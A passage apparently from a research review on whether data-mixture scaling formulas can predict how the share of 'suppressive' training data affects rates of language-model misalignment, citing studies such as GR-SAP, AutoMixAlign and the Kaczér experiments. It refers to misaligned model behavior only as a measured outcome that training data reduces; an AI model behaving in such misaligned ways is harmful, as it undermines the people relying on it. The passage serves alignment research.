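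As one source steadily replaces another, both formulas predict that the behavior will only rise or only fall, so neither could fit the reversal in *GR-SAP*, where increasing the dose helped at first and then hurt. Other formulas are more flexible. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), the effect of an extra 1% of a source depends on how much of it the mixture already contains. *RegMix-D* (2026) predicts a schedule of shares that changes during training, which could in principle capture effects of timing.

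No one appears to have fitted a mixture formula to a rate of misbehavior. *AutoMixAlign* comes closest. It adjusts the mixture during preference tuning to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, but it doesn't predict how behavior depends on each dataset's share of the mixture. Measuring behavior takes more work than measuring loss. As *Thomson* (2026) notes, each data point for post-training requires a full training run, followed by generating and grading answers on many tasks.

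Predictions for suppressive data may also be less accurate than those for ordinary sources. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found it harder to predict the effects of mixing data of different quality than of mixing languages or subjects, probably because the effect of quality depends on the model. *Thomson* warns that the best mixture for a small proxy model may not be the best for a larger one. This may be true of suppressive data too, since a 1% dose in the Kaczér experiments cut misalignment by nearly half in the 7B model but by less than a third in the 32B model. A developer who finds a good dose on a small model would still have to test several doses on the large one.
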